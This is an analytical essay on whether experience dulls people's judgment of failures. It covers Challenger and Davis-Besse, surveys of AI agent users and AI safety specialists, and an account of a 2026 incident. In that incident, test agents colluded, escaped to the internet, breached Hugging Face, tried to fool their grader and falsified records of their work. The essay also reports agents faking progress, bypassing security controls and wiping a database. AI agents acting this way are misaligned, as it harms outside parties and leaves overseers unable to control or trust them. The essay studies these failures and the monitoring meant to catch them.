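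Workers found the hole in the reactor's lid by chance while repairing a cracked tube, according to *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary from the US Department of Energy. No reviewer had deduced that it was there. The summary reports that an NRC task force judged the damage preventable and faulted the regulator, the owner and the wider industry for not following up on the lessons of earlier problems.

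### Rotation, peer review and red teams

The NRC has long limited resident inspectors to about seven years at one plant so they don't become too close to the people they oversee. Rotation may protect an inspector's independence, but Davis-Besse shows two weaknesses. The corrosion there took four years or more, so it could develop within one inspector's term. And an inspector who arrives after deposits have formed may take them for the plant's normal condition, unless a predecessor's pictures show that the lid used to be cleaner.

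Peer reviews bring in people who know the work but not the plant. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the US industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, sends a team to each American plant roughly every two years. INPO staff and experienced people from other companies make up the team. They watch the plant's employees at work, interview them, and compare what they see with the industry's best practices. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded after the Chernobyl disaster, organizes similar visits around the world.

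On that schedule, peer reviewers would have been at Davis-Besse while the lid was corroding, and they did not prevent the damage either. People from other plants can recognize a local bad habit, but they are less likely to question a belief that the whole industry shares. For years, the industry and the NRC had regarded cracks in these tubes as slow-growing and not urgent. INPO keeps its findings confidential so that plants will be candid, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often its reviews catch something serious.

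Peer reviewers may hesitate to criticize a respected plant, but a red team's job is to attack a plan or system by looking for ways to make it fail. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, studied red teams in 2003 and concluded that they need independence, capable members, the backing of senior leaders, and regular contact with the people whose plans they attack. They fail when the organization captures them, when they are too far from the decision to influence it, or when nobody takes them seriously.

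These conditions conflict. A red team that works closely with the planners will understand the plan better, but it may start to share their assumptions. NASA's launch reviews were formally adversarial, and anyone could attend, yet the reviewers had to rely on the booster project for their data. A red team for the O-rings would have needed the right to demand the temperatures of all 24 flights. It would also have needed someone senior who was prepared to delay a launch because of what the data showed.

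### Knowing how the story ends

These cases are famous because they ended badly or nearly did, and knowing the outcome makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Vaughan points out that every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts. Suppose a program has accepted 300 anomalies and a newcomer objects to 60 of them, including one that later destroys a spacecraft. The newcomer looks prescient after the accident, but managers who listened beforehand would have had to investigate all 60 without knowing that 59 were harmless.

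Warnings from before an accident are better evidence than memories from after it. Boisjoly and Ebeling gave their warnings before the explosion, so hindsight could not have influenced them. But the Commission looked for documents about O-rings because an O-ring had failed. Engineers may have written equally desperate memos about parts that never caused trouble, and no commission had a reason to collect them.

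The deposits at Davis-Besse raise the same problem. According to GAO, leaking coolant usually turns to steam and leaves dry boric acid crystals, which do not corrode steel. An inspector who had often seen such crystals would have had good reason not to worry. Judging how much the rust in the picture should have worried someone in 2000 would require comparing the picture with ones from undamaged reactors, even though the rust now looks like an obvious clue.

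Reforms are also hard to judge from accidents. Vaughan notes that the changes NASA made after Challenger may have prevented mistakes that nobody knows about, and that Columbia drew attention to the ones they didn't prevent.

Feynman partly guarded against hindsight by examining something that had worked. Challenger's main engines performed perfectly on its last flight, but he found that NASA had lowered its standards for them in the same way. NASA had originally planned to certify an engine for half the time that two test engines had run without failing. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, it allowed blades to run for as long as the one that had cracked soonest. Officials then redefined failure as a complete break, so a crack no longer counted.

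So standards had slipped for more than the part that failed, which supports Feynman's criticism of NASA as a whole. But slipping standards do not reliably predict a disaster, since the main engines never destroyed a shuttle. That record doesn't prove Feynman wrong about the engines. He thought the chance that they would cause a mission to fail was at least 1 in 500, and at exactly that rate, there was about a 76 percent chance that they would cause no failures in all 135 missions.

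## AI agent users who have and have not met a failure before

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a veteran–newcomer comparison of AI failures. Its survey, run in July and August 2026, covered 73 people who regularly hand tasks to AI agents. All of them had plenty of general experience with agents, so "veteran" here means someone who has met a particular type of failure before. The same person could be a veteran of one type and a newcomer to another.

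The researchers had drawn up a list of 23 types of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. For example, an agent may report work it never did, bypass a security control, or run for hours without making progress. Each participant received five of the 23 types, so between 14 and 17 people judged each one. For each type, participants read a definition and a scenario of about 150 words that a language model had written from Reddit reports. They said whether they had met this type of failure before and answered three questions on five-point scales.

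Of the 365 severity ratings, 187 came from people who had met the failure, 114 from people who had not but could imagine it happening in their work, and 64 from people who thought it would not happen to them. The table shows how much the last two groups' ratings differed from the first group's.

| | Not met, thought plausible | Not met, thought implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.60 higher | 0.84 higher |
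| Ease of noticing | 0.48 lower | 0.34 lower (could be chance) |
| Willingness to delegate similar tasks again | 0.87 lower | 0.98 lower |

This matches the habituation account, which predicts that people who have met a failure find it less serious and are readier to carry on. The severity gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Given the reported significance level, the 95 percent interval around 0.60 is no wider than about 0.24 to 0.96.

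### What the model holds constant

Simply comparing the two groups' average ratings would have been misleading, because few people had met the most severe failures. Only 1 of 14 participants had seen an agent expose private information, which had an average severity of 4.1, while 15 of 17 had seen an agent abandon a correct position to agree with them. Even if experience had no effect on judgment, people with experience would have given lower ratings on average because they were rating milder types of failure.

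Mittal and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, which in outline is

severity = b + 0.60 P + 0.84 I + u + v + e.

Here b is the baseline for people who have met the failure. P is 1 if the rater has not met it but thinks it plausible, and I is 1 if the rater thinks it implausible; otherwise they are 0. u is the rater's general tendency to give high or low ratings, v is how serious people generally consider this type of failure, and e is whatever remains. If a harsh rater gives a 5 to a type of failure that most people consider grave, u and v, rather than the rater's lack of experience, account for much of that 5.

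However, the model only partly adjusts for differences between raters. It compares failures that the same person has and has not met, but it also compares people who have met many failures with people who have met few. *Ordinal state‐trait regression for intensive longitudinal data* illustrates the difference with two separate questions, whether focused people are happier and whether a given person is happier when focused.

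The first comparison is more useful here, because differences between people who have met many failures and people who have met few cannot distort it. A model of this kind can safely combine the two comparisons only if a rater's general harshness is unrelated to how many failures they have met. If relaxed people are also quicker to say "yes, I've had that", part of the 0.60 reflects their temperament. *Random-Effects, Fixed-Effects and the within-between Specification for Clustered Data* (Dieleman and Templin, 2014) describes an alternative, first suggested in 1978, that estimates the two effects separately. Mittal and colleagues' data should allow this, because they include five ratings from each person.

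### Different events under one label

The questionnaire's wording creates a larger problem. Participants who had met a type of failure described the most recent time it happened to them and rated that event, while the others rated how serious the failure would be if it happened to them. The two groups therefore judged different incidents, although they read the same kinds of scenario, and no statistical adjustment for the type of failure can correct this.

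Failures of the same type can differ greatly in severity. In one of the scenarios, an agent departs from an agreed plan and wipes a company's entire production database. Mittal and colleagues call this type of failure "execution deviation", but someone who has met it before may only have had an agent skip a test.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a certain failure is a nuisance nine times out of ten, which everyone would rate 2, and a disaster one time in ten, which everyone would rate 5. People who have met the failure and rate their latest case will average 2.3. If three in ten of those who have to imagine it picture the disaster, they will average 2.9. That gap of 0.6 is almost exactly what the survey found, and it arises here without experience numbing anyone or teaching them anything.

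People may well imagine the worse version. *Time heals all wounds?* summarizes research in which people overestimated how strongly future events would affect them, usually because extreme cases are thought to be easier to remember and so come to mind first. But the findings on such forecasts are mixed. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 people to predict their moods. On average, they predicted negative feelings of 39.7 out of 100 for the coming week but reported 31.6 when they looked back on it. Their average forecast for the next day was almost exactly right. Judging an agent's failure is also different from predicting a mood, so this research makes it plausible that people imagine the worse version but doesn't show how much of the 0.60 this explains.

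The sample could also have produced a gap. Mittal and colleagues deliberately recruited frequent users, so the survey would have missed anyone who had given up on agents after a terrible failure. The respondents who had met a failure would therefore tend to be those whose failures had done little harm.

The participants' memories were also unreliable. When Mittal and colleagues asked them at the start to recall something that had gone wrong, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind being studied. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, though 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had met it. Some people who said they had never met a failure had probably met it and forgotten. If people mostly forget mild cases, the remembered ones will be more serious than usual, which would make the measured gap too small.

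### Numbness or competence

Part of the gap may reflect a change in the people who have met a failure. They also said the failure was easier to notice, which suggests that they had learned from meeting it. A user who knows what a false progress report looks like can catch the next one early and limit the damage.

But people can report only the failures they noticed. If an agent misled someone successfully, that person will say they have never met the problem. The experienced group's cases must therefore have been easier to notice than failures in general. They may also have been milder, since participants generally judged the types of failure they considered harder to notice to be more serious.

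Participants' responses to the failures are also hard to interpret. One participant's agent changed more than it was supposed to. The participant discarded the changes, redid the fix by hand and reviewed every change from then on, yet rated the failure only "slightly serious". Mittal and colleagues remark that such ratings do not reflect the work people describe. The participant may have come to regard redoing an agent's work as normal, although someone who had become numb to failures would be unlikely to start checking more.

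In the survey, people who had met a failure more often proposed better instructions or manual checks, while those imagining one more often proposed limiting what the agent was allowed to do. Mittal and colleagues consider the first group more pragmatic. However, a limit on permissions, unlike a manual check, keeps working when the user is tired or distracted.

Greater willingness to delegate is also weak evidence of numbness, because people may accept failures in exchange for the benefits. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports interviews with users who kept using AI after serious errors because it had expanded what they could do. One said their trust could not be broken because they had never trusted AI.

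*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) points in the opposite direction from the survey. The experiment randomly assigned 577 people to watch an AI tool make one, three or five errors in ten attempts at drawing diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Seeing more failures made people less willing to rely on the tool, which was reasonable because the errors were evidence of how often it fails. The experiment lasted only one session and did not measure severity, so it can't rule out numbness after months of use. It suggests that the survey participants' willingness to delegate came from something other than the failures themselves, such as the many tasks that had gone well.

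### What would decide between the explanations

Participants who had met a failure said whether this had happened once or twice, several times or many times, but Mittal and colleagues did not analyze these answers separately. If repetition lowers severity ratings, people who have met a failure many times should give lower ratings than people who have met it once or twice. If the ratings drop between "never" and "once or twice" and then stay level, the contrast between real and imagined cases is the more likely explanation. But people also become more competent with practice, so a steady decline would not show that they had become numb.

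Researchers could also ask everyone, including those who had met the failure, to rate the printed scenario. If the gap disappeared, the original result came from the two groups rating different events. If it remained, the groups judged the same event differently, and the next step would be to find out who was right.

Telling competence from habituation requires a reference standard, such as an independent estimate of the hours and data lost in each scenario. Competent veterans should give lower ratings than newcomers only to incidents from which the user could easily recover, and still give high ratings to those with lasting damage, so their ratings should follow the actual losses more closely. Habituated veterans would give lower ratings to damaging incidents too, and would be no better than newcomers at separating them from harmless ones. Because veterans can deliberately set a stricter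 criterion for high ratings, the study would also have to ask them what they thought each incident required someone to do.

Participants' own opinions of how easily they would notice a failure are a poor substitute for a test of whether they do.

### Who catches an agent's mistakes

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran such a test with 36 programmers. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, and in two of them the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

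More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success. This resembles the difference among factory auditors between knowing the job and knowing the site, in that understanding the work itself helped.

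The order of the tasks may also have mattered. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task had come in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is far from certain. If it holds up, a single success was enough to undo the alertness that a failure had produced. Users might then grow careless because agents usually work, rather than because they have seen many failures.

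Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, also found that expertise did not protect people. They gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents they had secretly manipulated to mislead them. Among participants who had received only a single general warning at the start, technical professionals afterward reported noticing something unusual 6.8 percent of the time, and other users 9.6 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that the professionals focused on the quality of the agent's output and trusted how it worked without checking.

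However, the difference may be due to chance. Li and colleagues report no significance test for it and give conflicting group sizes. If the sizes listed beside the percentages are right and each person did three tasks, the professionals noticed something in about 14 of 207 tasks and the others in about 33 of 342. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

Another of their results is more relevant to habituation. Participants who had, or thought they might have had, bad experiences with AI noticed something 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 5.0 percent for the rest. Users with such experiences also trusted agents less and said they checked them more. This is the opposite of what we would expect if bad experiences numbed people. But suspicious people may notice more of AI's mistakes in the first place and so report more bad experiences, in which case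 the experiences did not make them alert.

The smallest of these studies found no clear effect of experience. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers and watched 14 of them work with an AI coding assistant on tasks with unstated security risks. None mentioned security in their first instruction, though they had just discussed it in the interview. Two caught a problem, one by seeing that the assistant's code would let any user change another user's profile, and the other by asking the assistant whether any security concerns remained.

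One of the two had started work before AI assistants became common, and the other while they were spreading. None of the four developers who had used them throughout their careers caught anything, but this is weak evidence because the group is so small. If such developers caught these problems 30 percent of the time, there would still be a 24 percent chance that all four would miss them. The developers also chose their own tasks, so they did not face the same risks. Nobody in the study had more than five years' experience, so it compared newcomers with people who had only slightly more experience.

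## Surveys of AI specialists by familiarity with AI safety

In surveys of AI specialists, those who know the safety literature best are often the most worried about AI risk. This seems to count against attributing a gap between veterans and newcomers to habituation, because if exposure to AI risk dulled concern, the people who have studied it most should be among the calmest.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. Participants rated how well they knew four AI safety terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The terms included the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values) and more specialized ideas such as instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek some of the same things, including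 their own survival). Only 21 percent said they knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well.

Participants also rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average answers to three of them.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
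| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

These differences are large, but there were few safety researchers. Their averages are all multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so the group probably had seven people. Most of them had also taken part in the same fellowship.

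The pattern is weaker across the whole sample. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.

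A much larger survey found a similar but less clear pattern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It reports that respondents who had thought more about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave more weight to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The size of the difference is unclear because the paper's tables conflict. One shows a large difference, while another gives both groups a median of 5 percent.

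The surveys' results on seniority are more consistent. Senior and junior researchers gave similar probabilities of an extremely bad outcome, and time in the field had no significant effect on when people expected machines to outperform humans at every task. Years in AI research are therefore a poor proxy for knowledge of AI safety when sorting people into veterans and newcomers.

People who have used AI may be less worried about it. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 registered US voters, in which the third who had tried AI were generally less worried than the rest. But people who already liked the idea of AI were probably quicker to try it.

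### Why the most worried group may still have habituated

These surveys compare safety specialists with people outside their field, whereas the proposal is about how people change as they stay in the field. Suppose new safety researchers start with an average concern of 4.6 out of 5 and years of work lower this to 4.0, while other AI researchers stay at 3.2. A survey would show that the safety veterans were more worried than other AI researchers, even though their own concern had fallen. Medical students presented a similar problem, because beginners rated pain higher than both senior students and people outside medicine.

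Safety researchers may well have been more worried to begin with, since worry can lead people to take up safety research and learn its vocabulary. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think a lot about AI's impacts because they are already concerned. Field leans instead toward the explanation that some skeptics are unconcerned because they don't know the research.

Field's survey included an experiment that could have supported this explanation. It randomly assigned participants one of four short readings. Three warned about powerful technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but too little to show that they had an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study might do, so the experiment does not rule out either explanation.

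General concern about AI also differs from a severity rating of one incident. A researcher who fears that future systems will escape human control may consider a deleted database trivial by comparison.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, found that a risk's rank for concern can differ from its rank for severity. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, on a scale that defined each level of harm. For example, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Each expert also picked the three most concerning risks from the full list. The risk of overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but only twentieth for severity.

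Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own expertise may have stood out to them more, or that people cared about things the severity scale did not capture. The first would resemble a veteran–newcomer gap, with people who don't specialize in a risk more alarmed by it than specialists are. But the two rankings come from different groups answering different questions, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

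Even measures of general concern don't always move together. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, while the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose slightly, from 68 to 70 percent. Someone who saw only the first change might conclude that the field was becoming desensitized to risk.

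According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace led another round of the survey in 2024. Repeated surveys can track opinion across a field, but people join and leave between rounds, so a fall in average concern doesn't show that anyone became less concerned.

### Reactions to the same event

In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky on the danger of superhuman AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments in a conversation with Soares, and the audience asked questions. The event lasted about an hour.

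*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports 89 audience members' estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent, both before and after the event. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the arguments before.

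| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who already knew more were less alarmed by the event. Habituation would produce this pattern, but we would also expect it from people who had already taken the arguments into account.

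Suppose two people put the chance of disaster at 50 percent, and the event presents three arguments that should each multiply the odds by 1.3. All three are new to the first person, who should move to about 69 percent. The second person had already counted two of them in reaching 50 percent, and should move only to about 57 percent. The first person moves almost three times as far, even though both give each new argument the same weight.

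A veteran who was simply tired of hearing about extinction would also have changed their views very little. The size of a reaction is therefore a poor measure of habituation unless the evidence is equally new to everyone. This is one reason to ask about severity separately from change of belief.

Before the event, the familiarity groups had similar estimates. Afterward, people more familiar with AI safety tended to give lower ones (a correlation of −0.25). The gap opened because the newcomers raised their estimates, while most of the veterans did not change theirs. A researcher who surveyed the audience only at the end might have wrongly concluded that the veterans had become numb. New AI safety staff who have just read the field's most alarming books could produce a similar gap in their first months at work.

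Only two of the ten self-described experts in the Harvard figures changed their answers, so their apparent move downward could easily be chance. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares also asked about earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard several surprising arguments might have underestimated their earlier knowledge, which would exaggerate the pattern in the table.

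### Differences between research roles

A person's role can affect judgments of AI risk too. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) gave 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics the same four scenarios. These described programmers losing their skills by relying on AI assistants; languages disappearing because AI works better in English; biased AI tools in courts, hospitals and hiring; and an AI with the wrong goals that could cause human extinction.

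Governance researchers, who work on policy, law and economics, thought it more likely than technical researchers did that the harms in the scenarios had already appeared (an average of 2.58 against 2.02 on a five-point scale). The groups' ratings of overall risk, which combined likelihood with severity, did not differ significantly. A survey with only one of these questions could have missed the difference or made it seem more general than it was.

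The evidence for the difference is also weaker than it looks, because Bo and colleagues pooled the answers across scenarios and counted one person's four ratings as if they came from four people. When they analyzed the scenarios one at a time, they found a significant difference between governance and technical researchers only for the disappearance of languages.

Even so, a difference of this size could distort a comparison of veterans and newcomers. Suppose a laboratory has recently expanded its policy team, so that 70 percent of its newcomers but only 20 percent of its veterans work on governance, and everyone else is a technical researcher. If role affected severity ratings as much as it affected imminence in this study, the newcomers' average would be 0.28 higher even if experience made no difference. The laboratory would need to compare veterans and newcomers in the same role. Bo and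 colleagues recorded years of research experience, which ranged from one to more than ten, but they compared the scenario ratings only by discipline.

Specialists' employers may also affect their views. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more skeptical than researchers at leading AI companies that AI would cause explosive growth by automating its own development. The company researchers may have known more about the latest systems or had more faith in their employers' plans. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the difference could also reflect who agreed to talk.

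### People who leave and people who stay

Field and colleagues' interviewees included seven researchers at leading AI companies and four who used to work at one. A survey of current staff would have missed those four, and departures like theirs can by themselves create a gap between veterans and newcomers.

A laboratory can calculate how much of a gap departures could explain. Let M be the average rating that a group of recruits gives an incident on their first day, L the average among those who later leave, and q the share who leave. If nobody's judgment changes, the average among those who stay will be lower than M by

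q / (1 − q) × (L − M).

In the invented example of the deleted database, newcomers gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 and veterans 3.1, a gap of 0.7. Suppose the veterans' original group, including colleagues who have since left, would also have averaged 3.8 when hired. If a fifth of the group left and all of them would have given a 5, the rest would have averaged 3.5, so departures would explain 0.3 of the gap. For departures to explain all of it, at least 37 percent of the group would have to leave, all of whom would have given a 5. A laboratory that lost a smaller share can therefore rule out departures as the whole explanation.

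Departures can also hide habituation. If the one-fifth who left would all have given a 1, perhaps because they thought the work unimportant, those who stayed would have started with an average of 4.5. If habituation then lowered their average by 0.7, it would match the newcomers' 3.8. In this example, departures can hide a larger effect than they can create, because 3.8 is closer to the top of the scale than to the bottom.

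Public resignations are a poor guide to which of these is happening. People who resign in alarm have a reason to explain why in public, while people who no longer find the work urgent may quietly take another job. Outsiders could therefore conclude that the alarmed are leaving even if most people who leave are not alarmed. The reasons people give may also concern their employer's strategy rather than the seriousness of any incident. To measure the effect of departures, the laboratory would need severity ratings that people gave before they left.

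Many people alarmed about AI have also stayed at AI companies, so working at one evidently doesn't make everyone complacent. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The number of signatures alone doesn't show whether concern fades with exposure, because the signers could include both long-serving staff and people hired that spring. Comparing the share of each group that signed would be more informative. Even then, an engineer might sign because of what future models could do and still rate a present-day incident, such as a deleted database, a 2.

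## Staff and outsiders judging the same AI incidents of 2026

Staff and outsiders both published judgments of two serious AI incidents from the summer of 2026. In the first, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability communicated with each other without permission, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the second, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

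OpenAI's staff reacted calmly to early signs of the first incident, but an outside investigator later found it much worse than she had expected. This looks like habituation among the staff, though they also knew far less than the investigator did.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI traced the incident to May. The table shows who judged the situation at each stage and what information they had.

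| Date | Who judged | What they had seen | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using an unauthorized message board, and some forbidden internet access | Whatever they did, the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the board |
| June 27 | On-call staff | A security alert, which they traced to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
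| July 5 | Incident responders and their leaders | An outage, and evidence that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19–20 | Security staff | A new alert, then evidence linking the agents to the break-in | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

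The staff responded more strongly over time, first letting the test run and later shutting it down, whereas habituation would have weakened their response. But the evidence also became more serious, and different people may have handled each alert, so the sequence is little help in judging whether any one person had grown used to such alerts.

### Why the test kept running

The best-documented problem is that information did not reach the leaders who needed it. Two groups at OpenAI knew about the message board before July 5, but the leaders who handled that day's alert did not. They saw a security fault, repaired it and let testing resume, and agents were back on the internet by July 8. Senior NASA officials similarly missed the link between cold weather and O-ring damage because the chart they saw did not mention temperature. A leader who had joined OpenAI that week would have been no better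 placed to see the danger.

The on-call staff did know about the board, so their decision on June 27 needs a different explanation. OpenAI's timeline records the decision but not the reason for it. The staff's role may have mattered. Security staff who get an alert usually want to know whether there is an intruder, and suspicious network activity is roughly what one would expect from a test of hacking ability, so tracing the alert to the test may have seemed to settle the matter. Someone who studies AI alignment might have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone had a message board.

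They may also have been short of time or colleagues to consult, since June 27 was a Saturday and July 5 was the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend. However, staff began stopping the tests on July 19, which was also a Sunday.

Habituation is still possible. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a common problem in training and testing, so staff who had seen hundreds of cases might have seen the message board as just another one. But the timeline doesn't show how many similar alerts the on-call staff had handled or how long they had worked there, so it is unclear whether they were veterans of the field, of such incidents or of this system.

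Hindsight makes the decision look worse than it may have looked at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI used two different wordings on the same day. In its technical report, it concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its blog post summarizing the findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

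Choosing between "could" and "should" requires knowing about the alerts that came to nothing. Suppose one in 200 such alerts comes before a serious breach that stopping the test would prevent. Staff who never stop a test will be right 199 times out of 200, and the public will hear only about the other time. Stopping every time would still be the better policy if a breach were more than 200 times as bad as an interrupted test, which is plausible. The interruption in early July lasted about two days, whereas the breach exposed another company's systems and led OpenAI to shut down a family of models and put its largest planned training run on hold. The on-call staff could therefore have judged the odds correctly and still have required too much evidence before acting.

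OpenAI's remedies address this problem more directly than they address habituation. The company is writing clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This lowers the criterion for stopping a test, regardless of who is on call or how many alerts they have seen.

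### An experienced investigator who was new to the site

OpenAI also let in three outside investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked on site at OpenAI for a total of six days.

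Their task was to understand the agents' behavior, so they were not judging the same thing as the on-call staff. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, while Redwood Research's copy of the report (2026) gives the period as June 26 to July 13. Both periods exclude the internal team's observation in late May, and Fortune's also excludes the June 27 decision.

Cotra has worked on AI risk for years but was new to OpenAI's systems. In an essay written the week the report came out, she listed what she had gotten wrong at the start. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, but about 1,200 had communicated and about 700 of those had worked together against Hugging Face. She had pictured occasional notes between them, but there were more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week. She had also assumed that the agents wanted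 to steal the answers to their test, but they already had a way to get the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool the automatic grader. She was also surprised that the agents were willing to help each other at the expense of their own tasks and that they tried to falsify records of what they had done.

Cotra concluded that the incident was far more severe than any earlier publicly documented case of AI misalignment, in what the agents tried to do and what they achieved. She also feared it might be the last clear warning, because future agents could hide better.

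Her essay mixes severity with surprise and change of belief. Her surprise shows how far the facts differed from what she had pictured after the first public reports. The essay is also useful for comparing her views before and after the investigation. Her years in the field barely changed in that time, but she came to see the incident as much worse because she had learned more about it. A large difference in judged severity can therefore come from information alone.

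On June 27 the on-call staff knew even less than Cotra when she began. The break-in was two weeks away, and the message board she studied did not exist yet. Agents built it after OpenAI's repairs in early July wiped the first one. OpenAI was not running its monitors that read agents' written reasoning on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it already understood.

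Among auditors of factories that supply international brands, people with long experience who were new to the factory reported the most violations. Cotra was also experienced but unfamiliar with OpenAI, which may have helped. But people who already fear that AI could take over may also be quicker to see an early stage of takeover in a case like this. Her judgment alone is not enough to tell whether it came from her unfamiliarity with OpenAI or her existing views about AI.

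Not all insiders were calm. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes an OpenAI researcher known online as Roon as seeming spooked. By August 26, when OpenAI had put its information together, it was calling the incident a "warning shot", and Cotra used the same words. At least in public, insiders and outsiders had mostly come to agree.

A company's public statement is not a severity rating, though. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that same week. A company under investigation has reason both to show that it takes the matter seriously and to avoid admitting negligence. Either motive could have influenced the wording more than its staff's private views did.

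### Breaches as a security problem

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that security practitioners largely blamed AI companies for neglecting basic precautions and did not think AI had reached a new milestone in hacking. AI safety researchers, by contrast, largely saw an alignment crisis that would get worse as agents became more capable.

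Security practitioners are veterans of breaches but often newcomers to AI agents. Their reaction could reflect habituation, since someone who has investigated 100 break-ins may not be shocked by another. It could equally reflect expertise, since they know which precautions would have stopped this one.

A single severity rating would hide what the two groups disagree about. Suppose a security engineer rates the agents' conduct 2 out of 5 and the company's precautions 5, while an alignment researcher reverses the two scores. If asked only how serious the incident was, both might answer 5. A study could report this as perfect agreement, even though the two would spend the next year's safety budget on different things.

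Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the two. They agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately, and they think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the incident. But they do not think old security methods are enough, because agents will keep getting more capable and research on controlling them is unfinished. They want more investment in control, which they expect to achieve more than the same investment in alignment. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

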